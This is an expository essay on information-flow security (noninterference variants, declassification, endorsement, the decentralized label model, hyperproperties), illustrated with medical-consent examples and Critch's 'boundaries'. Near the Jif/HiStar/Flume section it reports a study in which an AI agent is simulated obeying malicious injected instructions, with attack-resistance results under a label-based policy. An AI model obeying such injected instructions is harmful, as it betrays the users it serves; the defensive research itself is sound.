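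Van der Meyden's alternative, *TA-security*, tracks the most that each domain may know about past actions. Call this ta(α, u) for a domain u after a sequence α. It starts out empty. When someone performs a further action a, there are two cases:

- If dom(a) may not interfere with u, then ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u).
- If dom(a) may interfere with u, then ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a).

In the second case, u adds the action and everything dom(a) was permitted to know at the time. A system is TA-secure if u sees the same thing after any two sequences with the same ta for u.

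In both histories, the records office's ta contains only the diagnosis when it acts, and the broker's contains only the application. The insurer combines the same two pieces in the same order, so its ta is the same and it is not allowed to see any difference. It is still allowed to learn which office contacted it first, because it deals with both directly.

Rushby's unwinding conditions guarantee a stronger property than the definition he proved them for. Van der Meyden (2015) showed that they are sound and complete for TA-security, so a machine that satisfies them can't leak the order of the diagnosis and the application. However, some TA-secure machines satisfy the conditions only after being expanded into infinite machines that record their whole history. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) gives more elaborate conditions that characterise TA-security on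 the original machine.

### What the intermediaries know together

Van der Meyden based his objection on the idea of *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by combining all their information. If outsiders can affect u only through certain intermediaries, then anything u knows about those outsiders should be distributed knowledge among the intermediaries. But the insurer knows the order, which the intermediaries could not deduce even by combining their information.

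The usual definition of distributed knowledge needs adjustment. Suppose two people each send the insurer a letter. The insurer knows which letter came first, although the senders might not be able to work it out together. Nothing has gone wrong, because the insurer saw both letters arrive. Van der Meyden therefore adds the order of the intermediaries' own actions to the information they pool. The two offices still can't tell whether the diagnosis came before the application.

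With further refinements of this kind, he proved that a system is TA-secure exactly when each domain's knowledge about the others is distributed knowledge among the domains that may affect it. A policy writer can use this result to explain the policy to the people it protects: "The insurer will know only what your surgeon's office and your broker, between them, could have told it about you."

However, the proof covers only policies without loops, and Critch's policy has one. A domain that can affect its own sources may learn more from their answers than the sources know, because it knows what prompted the answers. People affect their sources whenever they ask a question, so applying the theorem to a person's boundary would require extending it to policies with loops, which van der Meyden left for future work.

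### Passing on what one has never seen

Under TA-security, an intermediary can pass on only information it was permitted to know, but it need not have actually known it. Van der Meyden gives the example of someone who forwards an email attachment without opening it. Allowing this may be fine for a courier, but it is a serious weakness in a rule about a person's senses.

Suppose a stranger puts a sedative in a poker player's drink. The player glances at her cards, then passes out at her next thought. The glance is an action of P that comes after the drugging. Since E may affect P and P may affect V, both ipurge and TA-security allow the drugging to affect V, even though nothing she saw hinted at it. Critch's formula, however, counts the sedative as infiltration, because it depends on what P actually contains.

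A stricter definition, *TO-security*, lets an intermediary pass on only what it has observed. It rules out the sedative, since the drugging changed nothing she perceived. Of van der Meyden's definitions, it seems the closest to what Critch had in mind.

Roscoe and Goldsmith had already found the repaired definition too permissive and proposed two replacements in *What is intransitive noninterference?* (1999). Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues report in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (2011) that one of these is equivalent to the original purge definition, so it would again forbid the encryption controller from doing its job. The other is closely related to TO-security.

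### How hard the definitions are to check

Eggert and colleagues also worked out how long a computer needs to check each definition. In the table, n is the number of states of the machine, k the number of actions and d the number of domains. The table lists the definitions from strictest to most permissive, and any system that satisfies one also satisfies those below it.

| Definition | What an observer's view may depend on | Checking time grows at most like |
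|---|---|---|
| Original purge | Actions of domains with an arrow to the observer | n²kd |
| TO-security | Those actions, and what their domains had observed | No algorithm exists |
| TA-security | Those actions, and what their domains were permitted to know | n³k³d |
| Haigh and Young's repair | Every action that ipurge keeps, and the order of those actions | n³k²d |

For the three definitions that a computer can check, the algorithms run two copies of the machine side by side and look for a point where the observer would see a difference that the policy forbids. This was a large improvement for Haigh and Young's definition, since the best earlier method took doubly exponential time. But every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. A component with 30 bits has about a billion states, so n³ is about 10²⁷. These checks are practical for a small component or a simplified model, but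 not for every detail of a hospital's computers.

TO-security is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine for every finite machine whether it is TO-secure. Eggert and colleagues proved this by building machines that encode Post's correspondence problem, which no program can solve in every case. The problem is to decide, given two numbered lists of words, whether some sequence of numbers spells out the same text from both lists. The proof needs only four domains, but the arrows between them differ from those in Critch's policy. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a program could check TO-security for his policy.

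One way around this is to treat two states as alike to a domain exactly when the domain currently observes the same thing in both, and then apply Rushby's conditions. Any machine that meets these conditions is TO-secure, by induction over the sequence of actions, and a program can check a finite machine by comparing pairs of states. Zero infiltration is a similar requirement because it also takes the present contents of P as given. However, the test rejects some secure systems, such as those with a harmless intermediary that reports something it remembers but no longer sees.

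### Intermediaries who are people

All of these results assume a deterministic machine, and people are less predictable. Collusion makes no difference in deterministic systems, but Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012), in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, found that it becomes a problem in nondeterministic ones. Suppose the illness survey that sends a worker's employer s ⊕ r also sends the random bit r to her insurer. Alone, neither learns anything about her health, but together they can work out her true answer s. A policy that protects her from each separately is not enough if they talk to each other. Engelhardt and colleagues also found that it matters whether colluders share information while the system is running or only afterwards.

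A person may also change her mind about who can act as an intermediary. For example, a patient might want to stop her surgeon's office from dealing with her insurer. She would need a policy whose arrows can change over time, and *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) extends TA-security to such policies.

### What the intermediary may pass on

A faulty Crypto that copied every message to Black without encrypting it would satisfy the channel-control policy, because all the plaintext would go through Crypto, as the four arrows require. Rushby noted that specifying what Crypto and Bypass must do is a separate problem. Bypass needs its own rules because malicious software in Red could hide the text of a message in the header. Eggert and colleagues describe a design in which Bypass checks the structure and content of each header.

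The policy is still useful because it limits what engineers have to check. If Red can reach the network only through two small components, engineers can examine those two closely and don't need to trust Red. Engelhardt and colleagues make this argument for a similar design, but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee every security property one might want.

The intermediaries in a person's boundary are harder to examine. If someone threatens her into confessing, the confession leaves through her actions, so her boundary as Critch defines it stays intact, as it did when she read the forged letter. Similarly, a hospital could make the insurer's clerk the only route from a patient's file to her employer, so that he can confirm the dates of her absence. If he also tells the employer her diagnosis, he still complies with the policy, because the information passed through him.

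## Permitting particular crossings: declassification and endorsement

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad explains why rules against crossing boundaries need exceptions, using the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to cut her open to treat a tumour. An "overzealous boundary-protector" would prevent the surgery, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could do anything about it. Davidad thought Critch's *boundary protocols*, procedures by which an agent can allow a particular crossing, would be strictly better than boundaries alone if someone could work out the mathematics.

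Critch's test in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* is whether a crossing accords with the agent's own decision rule, as when the paramecium Bailey opens its membrane to Alex's DNA. But only the opening follows from Bailey's rule. Once the membrane is open, Bailey's inside depends on DNA that Bailey hasn't perceived, and Critch's formula counts that as infiltration.

The patient's case is harder because she is unconscious when the surgeon cuts. Her permission has to come from an earlier decision, and someone has to keep track of what that decision covered. The test also accepts too much. If a forged medical test result persuades her that she needs the operation, her decision rule still runs normally, so the test detects no violation.

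Security researchers handle exceptions by changing labels. *Declassification* deliberately lowers the secrecy label on some information, and *endorsement* deliberately raises the trust label. The term *downgrading* covers both. Some programming languages have a statement for each, so a programmer can write `bill := declassify(cost)` to make a secret cost public. When the hospital tells the insurer about the operation, it declassifies part of the patient's file. The operation is more like an endorsement, since it lets an outsider's decisions directly affect the inside of the patient's body. That comparison is an inference, because the research is about programs, not bodies.

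Downgrading breaks noninterference on purpose. Much of the research is about what a system can still guarantee afterwards.

### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sorted the existing definitions by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

"What" has an exact definition. One divides the possible secrets into groups and requires that an observer never be able to distinguish two secrets in the same group. To reveal only whether a number is odd or even, a program must satisfy this condition for all numbers m and n:

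if m mod 2 = n mod 2, then output(m) = output(n)

Noninterference is the special case in which all secrets are in one group. The hospital could group the patient's possible diagnoses by how long they keep people off work. Her employer could then learn the length of her absence but nothing that distinguishes two illnesses with the same recovery time.

This kind of definition does not account for how hard it is to infer one piece of information from another. If every diagnosis has a different encrypted form, the encrypted diagnosis distinguishes the same cases as the diagnosis itself. A policy that permits releasing the encrypted diagnosis therefore also permits releasing the diagnosis.

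"Who" matters because an attacker may take over a permitted release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that is allowed to record four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, he can collect all sixteen digits in four purchases. "Where" can mean a place in the program or a route between domains, such as the one through an encryption unit in Rushby's example. "When" can refer to an event, as when a seller releases a software key only after receiving payment. Sabelfeld and Sands left out "why" because they thought people should settle it before writing any code.

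They suggested that the same four aspects apply to endorsement. The patient's consent can therefore cover both kinds of crossing:

| Aspect | Telling the insurer (declassification) | The operation (endorsement) |
|---|---|---|
| What | The name and cost of the operation | Removal of the tumour |
| Who | She permits it and the billing office sends it | She permits it and the surgeon she named performs it |
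| Where | On the claim form | In the operating theatre |
| When | Once, after the operation | On the agreed date, unless she withdraws first |

This is a rough boundary protocol for one patient. Each row closes a loophole. Without the first row, the surgeon could also take out her appendix, and without the second, a trainee she has never met could operate. Whether others must also agree is a separate question.

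The last row requires a permission that can be withdrawn. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) uses policies that list which *locks* must be open before a given party may observe the data. The program opens and closes these locks as it runs. It could open a lock for the insurer when the patient signs, and close it if she withdraws her consent.

Closing a lock does not settle how the system may treat information it has already released. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of policy. After restrictions tighten, a *persistent* policy lets the system reveal the same information again, and a *transient* policy does not. If the patient withdraws her consent and the insurer asks for another copy of the claim form, the hospital may send one only under a persistent policy. An *erasure* policy can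 go further and require that no part of the system keep the information. Withdrawing consent to the operation is useful only before surgery begins.

### Four checks on a definition

Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed four principles for testing a definition of secure release. The last column of the table applies them to a hospital.

| Principle | Requirement | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
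| Semantic consistency | Rewriting a part that releases nothing, without changing what it does, doesn't affect whether the system is secure | Two offices behave identically, but only one passes because its procedures are worded differently |
| Conservativity | A system with no declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference | A hospital passes although it leaks files and no patient has permitted anything |
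| Monotonicity of release | Marking more releases as permitted can't make a secure system insecure | A patient permits one more disclosure, and the hospital's existing practice becomes a violation |
| Non-occlusion | A permitted release can't hide another leak | One signed form excuses every other disclosure |

They illustrated the fourth principle with a deliberately naive definition. Under this definition, a program is secure if, for any two runs, either an outsider sees the same thing in both or at least one run declassifies something. The definition satisfies the first three principles but fails the fourth, because a single declassification allows any other leak in the same run. Similarly, a hospital might treat a signed admission form as consent to every later procedure.

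A reasonable policy can fail one of these tests. For example, a policy might permit the release of an encrypted message or its key, but never both. A program that releases the key and also declassifies the message in a way that reveals nothing breaks this policy, but deleting the harmless declassification would make it comply, which violates monotonicity. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore treat a failed test as a warning that needs an explanation.

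### Checking a PIN

Even a harmless release can become harmful when someone repeats it. A bank that checks a PIN has to reveal whether each guess is right, and a wrong guess rules out one number. If all 10,000 four-digit PINs are equally likely, the average amount revealed by one guess is:

(1/10,000) × log₂(10,000) + (9,999/10,000) × log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

The PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so one guess reveals almost nothing. The table shows what happens if the bank allows more guesses and the guesser never repeats a number.

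| Number of guesses | Bits revealed if all are wrong | Chance that one of them is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 9,999 | 13.3 | 99.99% |

After 5,000 wrong guesses, the guesser has learned only one bit, because half the PINs are still possible. But half of all guessers would have found the PIN by then, and including them, 5,000 guesses reveal about 7.1 bits on average. Judging the bank's policy only by failed guesses would therefore badly underestimate the danger.

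A policy that covers only "what" can't account for repeated guesses. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that comparing a secret with chosen values can eventually reveal all of it, so under a definition based only on which secrets can be told apart, permission to run the test is equivalent to permission to publish the secret. That greatly overstates the leak if the bank blocks the card after three tries, but is about right if it never does. The bank therefore needs to limit the number of guesses as well as what each answer may contain.

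The form of the question also affects how much the answers reveal. If the bank answered questions such as "Is the PIN below 5,000?", 14 answers would be enough to find any PIN, because each can halve the remaining possibilities. An employer could narrow down a patient's illness in the same way, so if the patient lets the hospital answer yes-or-no questions about her health, her consent should specify which questions and how many.

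### Robust declassification

The credit card thief exploited a permitted release by influencing what it contained. *Robust declassification* rules this out by requiring that an attacker who interferes with a system learn no more than one who only watches.

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a one-line program that fails: p := u × s. The attacker can see p but not the secret s, and can change u, which starts at zero.

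| Value of u | What the attacker sees if s = 3 | What the attacker sees if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (he only watches) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (he interferes) | 3 | 5 |

The test needs all four runs because varying s shows whether the program releases anything, and varying u shows whether the attacker can affect the release. Roughly, two secrets that look the same under one attack must look the same under every other attack.

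Cecchetti and colleagues had to exclude what they call inept attacks from the comparison. In their example, a secret determines which of two attacker-supplied values the program publishes. An attacker who supplies the same value twice learns nothing, but only because he chose badly, since the program releases the secret in the same way whatever he does.

An attacker might also influence whether a release happens. Zdancewic (2002), in *Programming Languages for Information Security*, discusses a program in which an untrusted value determines whether the program declassifies a secret. His rule allows declassification only at points where untrusted data did not affect whether the program got there.

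Zdancewic called the resulting guarantee weak because it doesn't limit which secrets a program may release. A hospital that posted every diagnosis on its front door would satisfy robust declassification, as long as no outsider could influence what it posted. The condition is useful only alongside a rule about what a program may release.

### Transparent endorsement

A password checker has to endorse each guess, since a stranger's guess affects whether the system lets him in. Cecchetti and colleagues found that earlier languages would accept a faulty checker that labelled the guess as secret. This label allowed other code in the system to submit the password itself as the guess, so an attacker could log in without knowing the password.

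Their second example is an auction in which Alice and Bb each send a sealed bid to an auctioneer. The label on Alice's bid stops anyone from reading it unless she and Bob both agree, but it doesn't stop Bob from computing with it, so he sets his bid to hers plus one. If she bids 100, he bids 101 and wins by the smallest possible margin without ever seeing her bid. This is realistic because some encryption schemes, as Kanniwadi and Myers mention, let someone alter a message predictably without being able to read it.

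*Transparent endorsement* blocks both attacks by letting a system endorse information only if whoever supplied it could have read it. The auctioneer can comply by labelling each bid as readable only by its bidder, which stops Bob from using Alice's bid to construct his own. Kanniwadi and Myers point out that the original, more restrictive secrecy label had made the auction less secure.

The condition also stops Wittbold and Johnson's dishonest insider, who entered z ⊕ r so that an outsider would see z. The program would have to endorse the insider's entry before letting it affect a public output, but it can't endorse the entry because it is secret and comes from an untrusted source.

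### Nonmalleable information flow

A working password checker needs both kinds of downgrading, because it endorses the guess and then declassifies the answer, which the guess is supposed to influence. Cecchetti and colleagues could guarantee robust declassification only for programs that endorse nothing, and transparent endorsement only for programs that declassify nothing, so neither guarantee covers the checker.

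*Nonmalleable information flow* combines them. An attacker may influence a release only through a value that the program has endorsed. If two attacks lead the program to endorse the same guess, they must therefore have the same effect on the answer. A corresponding rule lets secrets affect endorsements only through what the program has already declassified.

Cecchetti and colleagues designed a *type system*, a set of rules that a compiler checks before a program runs. They proved that every program it accepts satisfies nonmalleable information flow, however often the program declassifies and endorses. They also proved that information an attacker can influence but not read never affects anything public or trusted in such a program. Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, summarise the rule a compiler can apply: information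 must be at least as trusted as it is secret before a program may downgrade it.

The 2017 definition depends on a record of every declassification and endorsement. If someone changed the faulty auction so that it always announced the same result, Bob could gain nothing, but the program would still fail the definition because the bad endorsement would be in the record. Kanniwadi and Myers avoid this by comparing attackers. A program satisfies their condition if, for every real attacker, a weaker attacker could produce the same trusted outputs and reveal the same information.

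| Condition | What the weaker attacker can observe | What the weaker attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Only what was public at the start | Nothing |
| Robust declassification | All public data | Nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | Only what was public at the start | Untrusted data, but only by supplying values of his own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | All public data | Untrusted data, but only by supplying values of his own |

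The faulty auction fails the last condition because nobody who has to supply his own number can always bid exactly one more than Alice.

Kanniwadi and Myers also proved that if their type system accepts a program, every attack on it is equivalent to one by an attacker who can act only at the declassify and endorse statements. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those statements. The proof, which they checked by computer, does not cover what an attacker learns when a program never finishes. It also assumes that everything between those statements follows the rules, which a compiler can check for a program but a hospital can't check for every conversation among its staff.

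Researchers still disagree about how to specify downgrading. *Assuming You Knew* (2026) concludes that it seems difficult to define downgrading purely by a program's behaviour, without referring to marks in the code. Kanniwadi and Myers gave such behavioural definitions for the conditions in the table, but their result about reviewers still refers to particular statements in the code. A rule about where a release happens probably has to refer to a place in the code. In *The Duality of Information Flow*, Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026) reject the usual view that downgrading requires a weaker form of noninterference. Their labels record both what information depends on and what it must not be used with, which lets them recover robust forms of downgrading while keeping a noninterference theorem.

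### Two conditions on consent

None of these researchers wrote about medical consent, but each half of nonmalleable information flow suggests a condition on it.

Robust declassification suggests that consent should be free of manipulation. Whoever wants access should not be able to influence whether the patient gives permission or what she permits, except through information that someone she trusts has checked. If she agrees to send the insurer "the documents listed on the request form", the insurer must not be able to add her scan to the list after she signs. The exception is necessary because the surgeon who wants to operate also advises her to have the operation. Another doctor could endorse the advice by confirming it. Nobody would have endorsed the forged test result, so consent based on it would not count, even though it follows her decision rule.

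Transparent endorsement suggests that nobody should approve a request containing something the requester could not have known. Suppose the insurer supplies software that runs inside the hospital and can read the patient's file but may not send anything from it to the insurer. The software fills in the insurer's request form by asking for page 7, which describes the patient's most serious illness. If the hospital approves the form as an ordinary request, the insurer gets the most sensitive page without having to find it. The insurer could not have known which page to ask for, so under transparent endorsement the hospital would have to reject the form.

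### Understanding and pressure

Transparent endorsement concerns what the requester could know, but valid consent also depends on what the patient knows. She might sign a form in a language she doesn't speak, or sign one while too drowsy from a sedative to follow it. Either form could satisfy every condition above, because a label can show that she was allowed to read the form but not that she understood it.

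The conditions deal with pressure only in part. If a patient's employer threatens to dismiss her unless she releases her diagnosis, robust declassification is violated, because the employer is influencing the release. But it is also violated if the employer offers her paid leave in return for a medical certificate, an offer many patients would welcome. It is not violated if the threat comes from a relative whom the policy trusts. Like Biba's integrity levels, the condition depends on the source of an influence, so it treats a threat, an offer and an honest argument from the same source alike.

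A hospital could also require that, before the operation, someone ask the patient to explain in her own words what the surgeon will do and, with her employer and family out of the room, ask her again whether she wants it. The policy could make her consent take effect only once the hospital has recorded both conversations. A computer can check that the records exist, but whoever was in the room has to judge whether she understood and was free to refuse.

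## Deciding whose permission counts: the decentralized label model

A patient's medical record usually contains more than her own information. It may include the surgeon's notes, the hospital's prices and a family history that describes her relatives. Before anyone releases part of the record, someone has to decide whose permission is needed.

The Bell–LaPadula model assumes a single authority, such as the Air Force, that decides how secret everything is. Secret information can be released only by a trusted subject, which everyone has to trust. A patient, a hospital and an insurer may have no one they all trust, and they may disagree about how secret the record is. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) proposed letting each party attach its own policy to the same data, and only that party could relax its policy. They developed the idea further in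 *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000).

### Owners and readers

In the decentralized label model, a label is a set of policies. Each policy has an *owner*, the principal it protects, and a list of *readers* the owner is willing to release the data to. Someone may read the data only if every policy in the label allows it.

Suppose the patient allows her surgeon and her insurer to read her information, and the hospital allows the surgeon and an auditor to read its own. A record that combines the two gets both policies:

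{patient: surgeon, insurer; hospital: surgeon, auditor}

Only the surgeon is on both lists, so only she may read the combined record. Even the patient can't read it, because owners don't automatically count as readers.

| Change to the label | Who may then read the record |
|---|---|
| None | Surgeon |
| The patient adds the auditor to her policy | Surgeon, auditor |
| The hospital adds the insurer to its policy | Surgeon, insurer |
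| The patient adds herself to her policy | Surgeon, until the hospital adds the patient too |
| Both owners remove their policies | Everyone |

The hospital alone could not have given the auditor access. The auditor was already on the hospital's list, and only the patient's policy excluded them. This is why each owner needs a separate list. If the label had recorded only the two owners and the one reader they agreed on, nobody could tell that the auditor lacked only the patient's permission.

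Combining data still makes labels stricter, as in Denning's lattice, but now each owner can remove her own part of the restriction. An earlier model, ORAC, also gave policies owners, but according to Myers and Liskov, it had no form of declassification, and its labels could rise until they were too restrictive.

Like a noninterference policy, the labels apply only inside the system, so they don't restrict what the insurer's clerk tells the patient's employer.

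### Acting for someone else

One principal *acts for* another if it has all the other's powers. The relation is transitive, so if a manager acts for the surgeon and the surgeon acts for the patient, the manager acts for the patient. A group can be represented as a principal that each member acts for. Programs run with the authority of certain principals, or of none. A program without the patient's authority may compute with her data, but it can't relax her policy.

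To state the rule exactly, let o(I) be the owner of policy I, and let R(I) be everyone who may read under it, including anyone who acts for a listed reader. Policy J is at least as strict as policy I, written I ⊑ J, if:

o(J) acts for o(I), and R(J) ⊆ R(I)

For labels, L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that every policy in L₁ has a policy in L₂ that is at least as strict. Any program may make that kind of change. To relax a label, a program needs authority. Let Lₐ contain one policy with no readers for each principal whose authority the program has. The program may then change L₁ to L₂ if:

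L₁ ⊑ L₂ ∪ Lₐ

A policy with no readers is at least as strict as any other policy with the same owner. When a program with the patient's authority adds the auditor as a reader, {patient: no readers} is at least as strict as her old policy, and the hospital's policy hasn't changed. A program with only the hospital's authority can use only {hospital: no readers}, which can't substitute for the patient's policy unless the hospital acts for her.

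The acts-for relation is therefore as important as the lists. If an admission form made the hospital act for the patient, she would lose her veto over all her data. She would have to agree to that, since creating the relation requires the authority of the principal who gives the power away. But she doesn't control who can act for her readers. The surgeon can give a secretary that power without asking the patient, and the secretary may then read whatever the surgeon may.

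If a merger left one company acting for both the insurer and the auditor, that company could read the combined record even though neither owner had changed anything. It would satisfy the patient's policy as the insurer and the hospital's policy as the auditor.

Myers and Liskov designed their comparison of labels to allow for such changes. If the patient's policy allows only the surgeon, a program may not replace it with two policies, one allowing the surgeon and the insurer and the other the surgeon and the auditor. Today only the surgeon satisfies both, but if the insurer and the auditor merged, the merged company would too.

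### Guarantees about where data came from

An integrity policy has an owner and a list of *writers*. The owner guarantees that nobody except the writers has affected the data. For example, a hospital could label a blood test {hospital: laboratory}. Any program may add a writer, because that weakens the guarantee. Removing a writer or adding a new guarantee is a form of endorsement and requires the owner's authority.

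Extra policies have opposite effects in the two kinds of label. An extra confidentiality policy gives one more party a veto over releasing the data, so joint data can be released only if every party agrees. An extra integrity policy adds a guarantee that a recipient can ignore, since the recipient doesn't need guarantees from everyone to trust the data. If the surgeon's computer accepts only results that the hospital guarantees, it makes no difference whether the insurer guarantees them as well.

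Myers and Liskov also label programs, so that a result is no more trusted than the program that computed it. For the accounting program that skipped the opening balance, the label on the wrong total would list the programmer among the writers. The practice could then see whom it had relied on, but not that the total was wrong.

### Giving up a veto for a medical study

Myers and Liskov illustrated the model with an example in which researchers study many patients' records. A data extractor, which the patients trust to act for them, removes names and other identifying details. The researchers then analyse the data with another party's statistics package, which uses a private database.

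| Stage | Label | Who may read |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's history | {patient: patient, hospital} | Patient, hospital |
| Her extracted data | {researchers: patient, researchers} | Patient, researchers |
| The data given to the package | {researchers: researchers, package} | Researchers, package |
| The result of the analysis | {researchers: researchers, package; package: package} | Package |
| The result after the package releases it | {researchers: researchers, package} | Researchers, package |
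| The published result | { } | Everyone |

The package can't leak the patients' data because it is only a reader of that data, and the researchers can't see the package's database. Neither side has to inspect the other's programs.

But from the second row on, the patient owns no policy, so she can't stop the researchers from publishing. Myers and Liskov considered publication acceptable if the study had too many patients for anyone to extract information about an individual, but the labels don't enforce that condition. If the extractor had kept every patient's policy, publication would have needed every patient's approval, so one refusal among 10,000 could have blocked it. The study works because the patients give up their vetoes and trust the extractor and the researchers instead.

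### Jif, HiStar and Flume

Myers and Liskov built the model into Jif, an extension of the programming language Java. Its compiler checks most of the labels before a program runs. This saves time at run time and avoids a leak, because a check that fails during a run can reveal something about the data. Their example, a password checker, needed only three annotations beyond ordinary Java: a label on the passwords, a statement of whose authority the program had, and a declassification of the answer. The compiler confirmed that the owner of the passwords had authorised the release, but the programmer had to judge whether the answer revealed too much.

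Jif did not support multithreaded programs, and as of 2000 nobody had proved that it enforced noninterference. It also assumed a computer that all the parties trusted. Zdancewic relaxed that assumption with Jif/split, a prototype that divided a program among several machines so that no single machine needed everyone's trust.

Later researchers moved ownership into operating systems, where it could also cover programs written in other languages. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) describes a system in which any program can create a new secrecy category and thereby own it. Owning one category gives no power over any other, and HiStar has no all-powerful administrator. Administrators can still reclaim storage by deleting things they can't read.

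HiStar could run a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines without trusting it to keep users' files private, because only a separate 110-line program had permission to pass on the scanner's findings. Zeldovich and colleagues found the system's speed reasonable for ordinary Unix applications. They had more trouble working out what a release revealed, because even one published bit, such as whether any file was infected, could in principle be any bit of the user's data if the scanner was malicious.

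Flume brought similar controls to Linux. In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (2007), Krohn, Yip and colleagues tested it mainly on MoinMoin, a 91,000-line wiki program. They changed about 2% of its code and moved its access rules into a separate module of about a thousand lines. Bugs elsewhere in the wiki could no longer break those rules, and the new version closed at least three existing security holes. It was 43% slower at reading pages and 34% slower at editing them. Flume also relied on all of Linux being secure, whereas HiStar relied on a much smaller kernel. A successful port doesn't prove that a system is secure, so Krohn and Tromer took up that question in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*.

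These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but the approach has spread. In *Expressing Information Flow Properties*, Kozyri, Chong and Myers (2022) list uses of information-flow control in web browsers, distributed systems and blockchains. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) apply it to AI agents, which have to write their actions as programs that pass a type checker before running. For information flow, Zhou and colleagues reused LIO, a library with labels designed for parties who distrust one another.

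Zhou and colleagues simulated a worst case in which part of the agent obeyed any malicious instruction it read. Without a policy, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 460 of 735 attacks and completed its own task in 557 runs. With a policy based on Biba's low-water-mark rule, it resisted all 735 attacks but completed its task in only 312 runs. The policy can also block legitimate actions.

### Relatives, guardians and divided institutions

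None of these systems specifies how people should share authority. Suppose a patient's tumour comes from an inherited gene variant that her brother has an even chance of carrying, so her test result is partly about him. If both of them own policies on the result, he can stop her from showing it to her surgeon. If she is the only owner, she can post it online. If the owner is a group called "family", any member can release the result, because each member acts for the group.

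The model thus directly supports giving everyone a veto or letting anyone release the data. A family that preferred a majority vote could give its authority only to a program that counts votes. But then the label would not show the voting rule, which would be in the program.

The same choice arises inside institutions. Suppose a hospital's research office wants to share a record with a university, but the hospital's legal office objects. The research office can release the record alone if both offices act for the hospital, but the legal office can block the release if each office owns a policy. Whoever sets up the principals therefore decides in advance which office wins. Critch's test of consent doesn't help until the hospital has settled its own decision rule.

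The basic acts-for relation transfers all powers or none, so it fits guardianship poorly. A father who acts for his teenage daughter can consent to her operation, but he can also read her therapist's notes and send them to her school. Myers and Liskov suggest splitting the relation into narrower ones, such as *reads-for* and *declassifies-for*. The father could then permit her surgeon to see the notes without reading them himself. One could also represent the daughter as several principals, one for each area of her life, and let the father act for only some of them.

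Under the model, appointing a guardian requires the authority of the person whose powers are being transferred, which an infant or an unconscious patient can't give. A court or a hospital would already have to act for the patient to appoint someone else. The acts-for relation also doesn't require the guardian to serve the ward's interests, so a guardian who sells the ward's data still complies fully with the model.

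### Who becomes an owner

Myers and Liskov describe owners as the original sources of the data, but a computer can't determine who those are. In practice, data gets its owners from the label of the input channel it arrives through. If a hospital labels its scanner {hospital: surgeon}, the patient owns no policy on her own scan, and the model treats her as having allowed everyone to read it. Every later check could work correctly and still enforce only the hospital's policy.

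In HiStar and Flume, whoever creates a category owns it. That suits a program protecting its own files, but the hospital creates the file that holds the patient's scan.

Critch's definition suggests another default, although neither he nor Myers and Liskov propose it. Any information exfiltrated from an agent could start with a policy owned by that agent. The patient would then own a policy on her scan, which would still apply when the hospital sent the scan to the insurer, a step that Critch's measure does not capture.

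This default would cover too much in some cases and too little in others. A colleague who noticed the patient blush would need the patient's permission to mention it. What the patient told her surgeon in confidence would start with no protection, because she released it by speaking. If a hidden device extracted a friend's secret from her memory, she, not her friend, would own the policy on it.

Sometimes the law also overrides the person whom the data describe. Kozyri and colleagues give the example of a health department that may share patient data with an immigration department only with a specific warrant. One could express this in Myers and Liskov's model by making the court act for the patient or by making it the owner in her place. Either way, the court gets a power that she never granted, and a legislature has to decide whether the court should have that power.

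## Checking a policy: sets of runs, proof and the refinement paradox

Suppose a hospital forbids its billing program to write to the network after reading a patient's file. A single log can show that the program broke this rule, for instance by reading a file at 10:02 and writing to the network at 10:03, but it can't show that the program violated noninterference. If the program sent an employer the message "back in six weeks", an auditor would also have to know what it would have sent for a patient with a different diagnosis.

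### Rules about one run and rules about many

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave this difference an exact form. A *trace property* is a set of runs, namely those that a rule allows. A *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets. A system is itself a set of runs, so a hyperproperty amounts to a list of the systems that a policy allows. For a system T, a trace property P and a hyperproperty H:

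T satisfies P if T ⊆ P

T satisfies H if T ∈ H

An auditor can check a trace property one run at a time. With a hyperproperty, whether a run is acceptable can depend on the system's other runs. Access control is a trace property because an auditor can check each request against the requester's rights. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined needed hyperproperties. They didn't claim this for every such policy, since researchers have no agreed definition of an information-flow policy. Hyperproperties also include requirements unrelated to secrecy, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs.

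A *safety property* is a trace property that forbids a "bad thing", such as the network write, that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. In *hypersafety*, the bad thing is a finite set of unfinished runs, and in *k-safety* it involves at most k of them. Suppose a hospital splits the key to an encrypted file into three shares, and each run of a program outputs at most one share. It takes at least three runs to reveal the key, so a rule against giving away all the shares is 3-safety. For a deterministic program that always finishes, noninterference is 2-safety, because two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs are enough to refute it.

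### Two copies of a four-line program

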